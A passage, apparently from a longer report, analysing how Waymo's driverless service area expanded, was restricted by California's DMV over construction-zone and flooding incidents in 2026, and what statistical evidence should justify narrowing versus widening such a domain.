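Waymo's freeway service is a documented case of a domain that widened, narrowed and widened again. Public freeway rides began in November 2025 in the Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to Knutsson, in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. They later expanded to Miami and Austin. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the company's general approach to expansion as a series of steps including closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads.

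Waymo supported its return to freeways in June mostly by describing its new software. According to the recall report, the software recognises construction zones better, gives them more suitable priority over other hazards and slows the vehicle when it may be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and enabled more help from remote staff. The report contains no test results or failure rates. Waymo may well have had them, but outsiders can't judge from the report how much the risk had fallen.

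A short period on the road couldn't have settled the question either. The dated incidents before the recall happened on three days within 38 days. Vehicles that failed on the same day may have met the same closure, so counting three incidents is safer than counting 13. At that rate, and with the same mileage, Waymo would have needed 38 days without an incident to show with 95% confidence that the risk had fallen at all. Showing a tenfold reduction would have taken more than a year. Waymo filed its amended report one week after freeway driving resumed.

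The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. The June remedy therefore left a recurring weakness. It may still have had some effect, because the number of incidents also depends on how far the vehicles drove on freeways.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's freeway driving from 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department's spokesperson called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because vehicles kept entering active construction zones. Three vehicles had entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, on 9 November according to Rivers or 5 November according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Another vehicle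 had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV also cited the May incidents and said that earlier corrections had failed to prevent new ones.

Waymo then paused freeway driving in all five areas where it had been available (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It continued testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, which lets it collect evidence outside the domain of its driverless service.

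### Flooding in San Francisco

On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded several streets in San Francisco. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that one Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* lists another vehicle disabled elsewhere in the city. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, and it paused the service at around 11 a.m.

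In April, the vehicle kept going when it should have stopped for the flooded road. On Oak Street, the vehicle stopped in a place that made the traffic worse, though a vehicle may have few good places to stop in a flood. Waymo had been following the storm, but the pause came too late for vehicles that were already stuck.

Before the next storm, Waymo agreed to pause its San Francisco service from 23 November, ahead of forecast heavy rain and unusually high tides (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). A pause based on a forecast avoids stranding vehicles in floodwater, but it also gives up trips on streets that stay dry. If only three in ten flood forecasts are correct, seven in ten such pauses are unnecessary. Pausing may still be worthwhile, because a planned pause lets vehicles finish their trips and return to a depot.

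### Different evidence for each direction

Developers should be able to narrow a domain on weaker evidence than they need to widen it. The monthly rule from the earlier example, which removes a cell after two failures in 100 encounters, is reasonable for narrowing. It removes a cell with a 3% failure rate 81% of the time and wrongly removes one with a 0.1% rate about 0.5% of the time. Using the same threshold to add cells would be dangerous, because a cell with a 3% failure rate has a 19% chance of failing at most once in 100 tests and being added.

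A single serious event can justify narrowing the domain before anyone knows the failure rate. Waymo restricted driving near likely floods on the same day as the April incident, four days before its safety board decided on a recall. A temporary restriction that proves unnecessary mainly reduces service, as long as vehicles already in the excluded conditions can leave safely. Developers also need to set a date for reviewing the restriction, or the domain will keep shrinking as in the example.

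To widen the domain, developers should first explain why the system failed. They then need to run new tests to confirm that the corrected version works, both in the conditions they want to add and in the old domain, where the correction may have broken something. If the results are good enough, a few vehicles can start driving in the new conditions, under a rule set in advance for when to withdraw them.

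A system or company can also need permission to widen a domain but not to narrow it. Basich and colleagues' system needs a person's agreement to try a level that is off limits, but it can return to a more closely supervised level that it already has permission to use. In California, Waymo could have stopped freeway driving without the DMV's approval, but it can't resume until it convinces the DMV. Potter reports that the department wants proof that the system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Neither Potter nor KQED mentions a maximum failure rate or a minimum number of tests. If the DMV doesn't set them before it sees the results, it will have to decide afterwards what counts as reliable, and Waymo won't know how much testing is enough when it starts.
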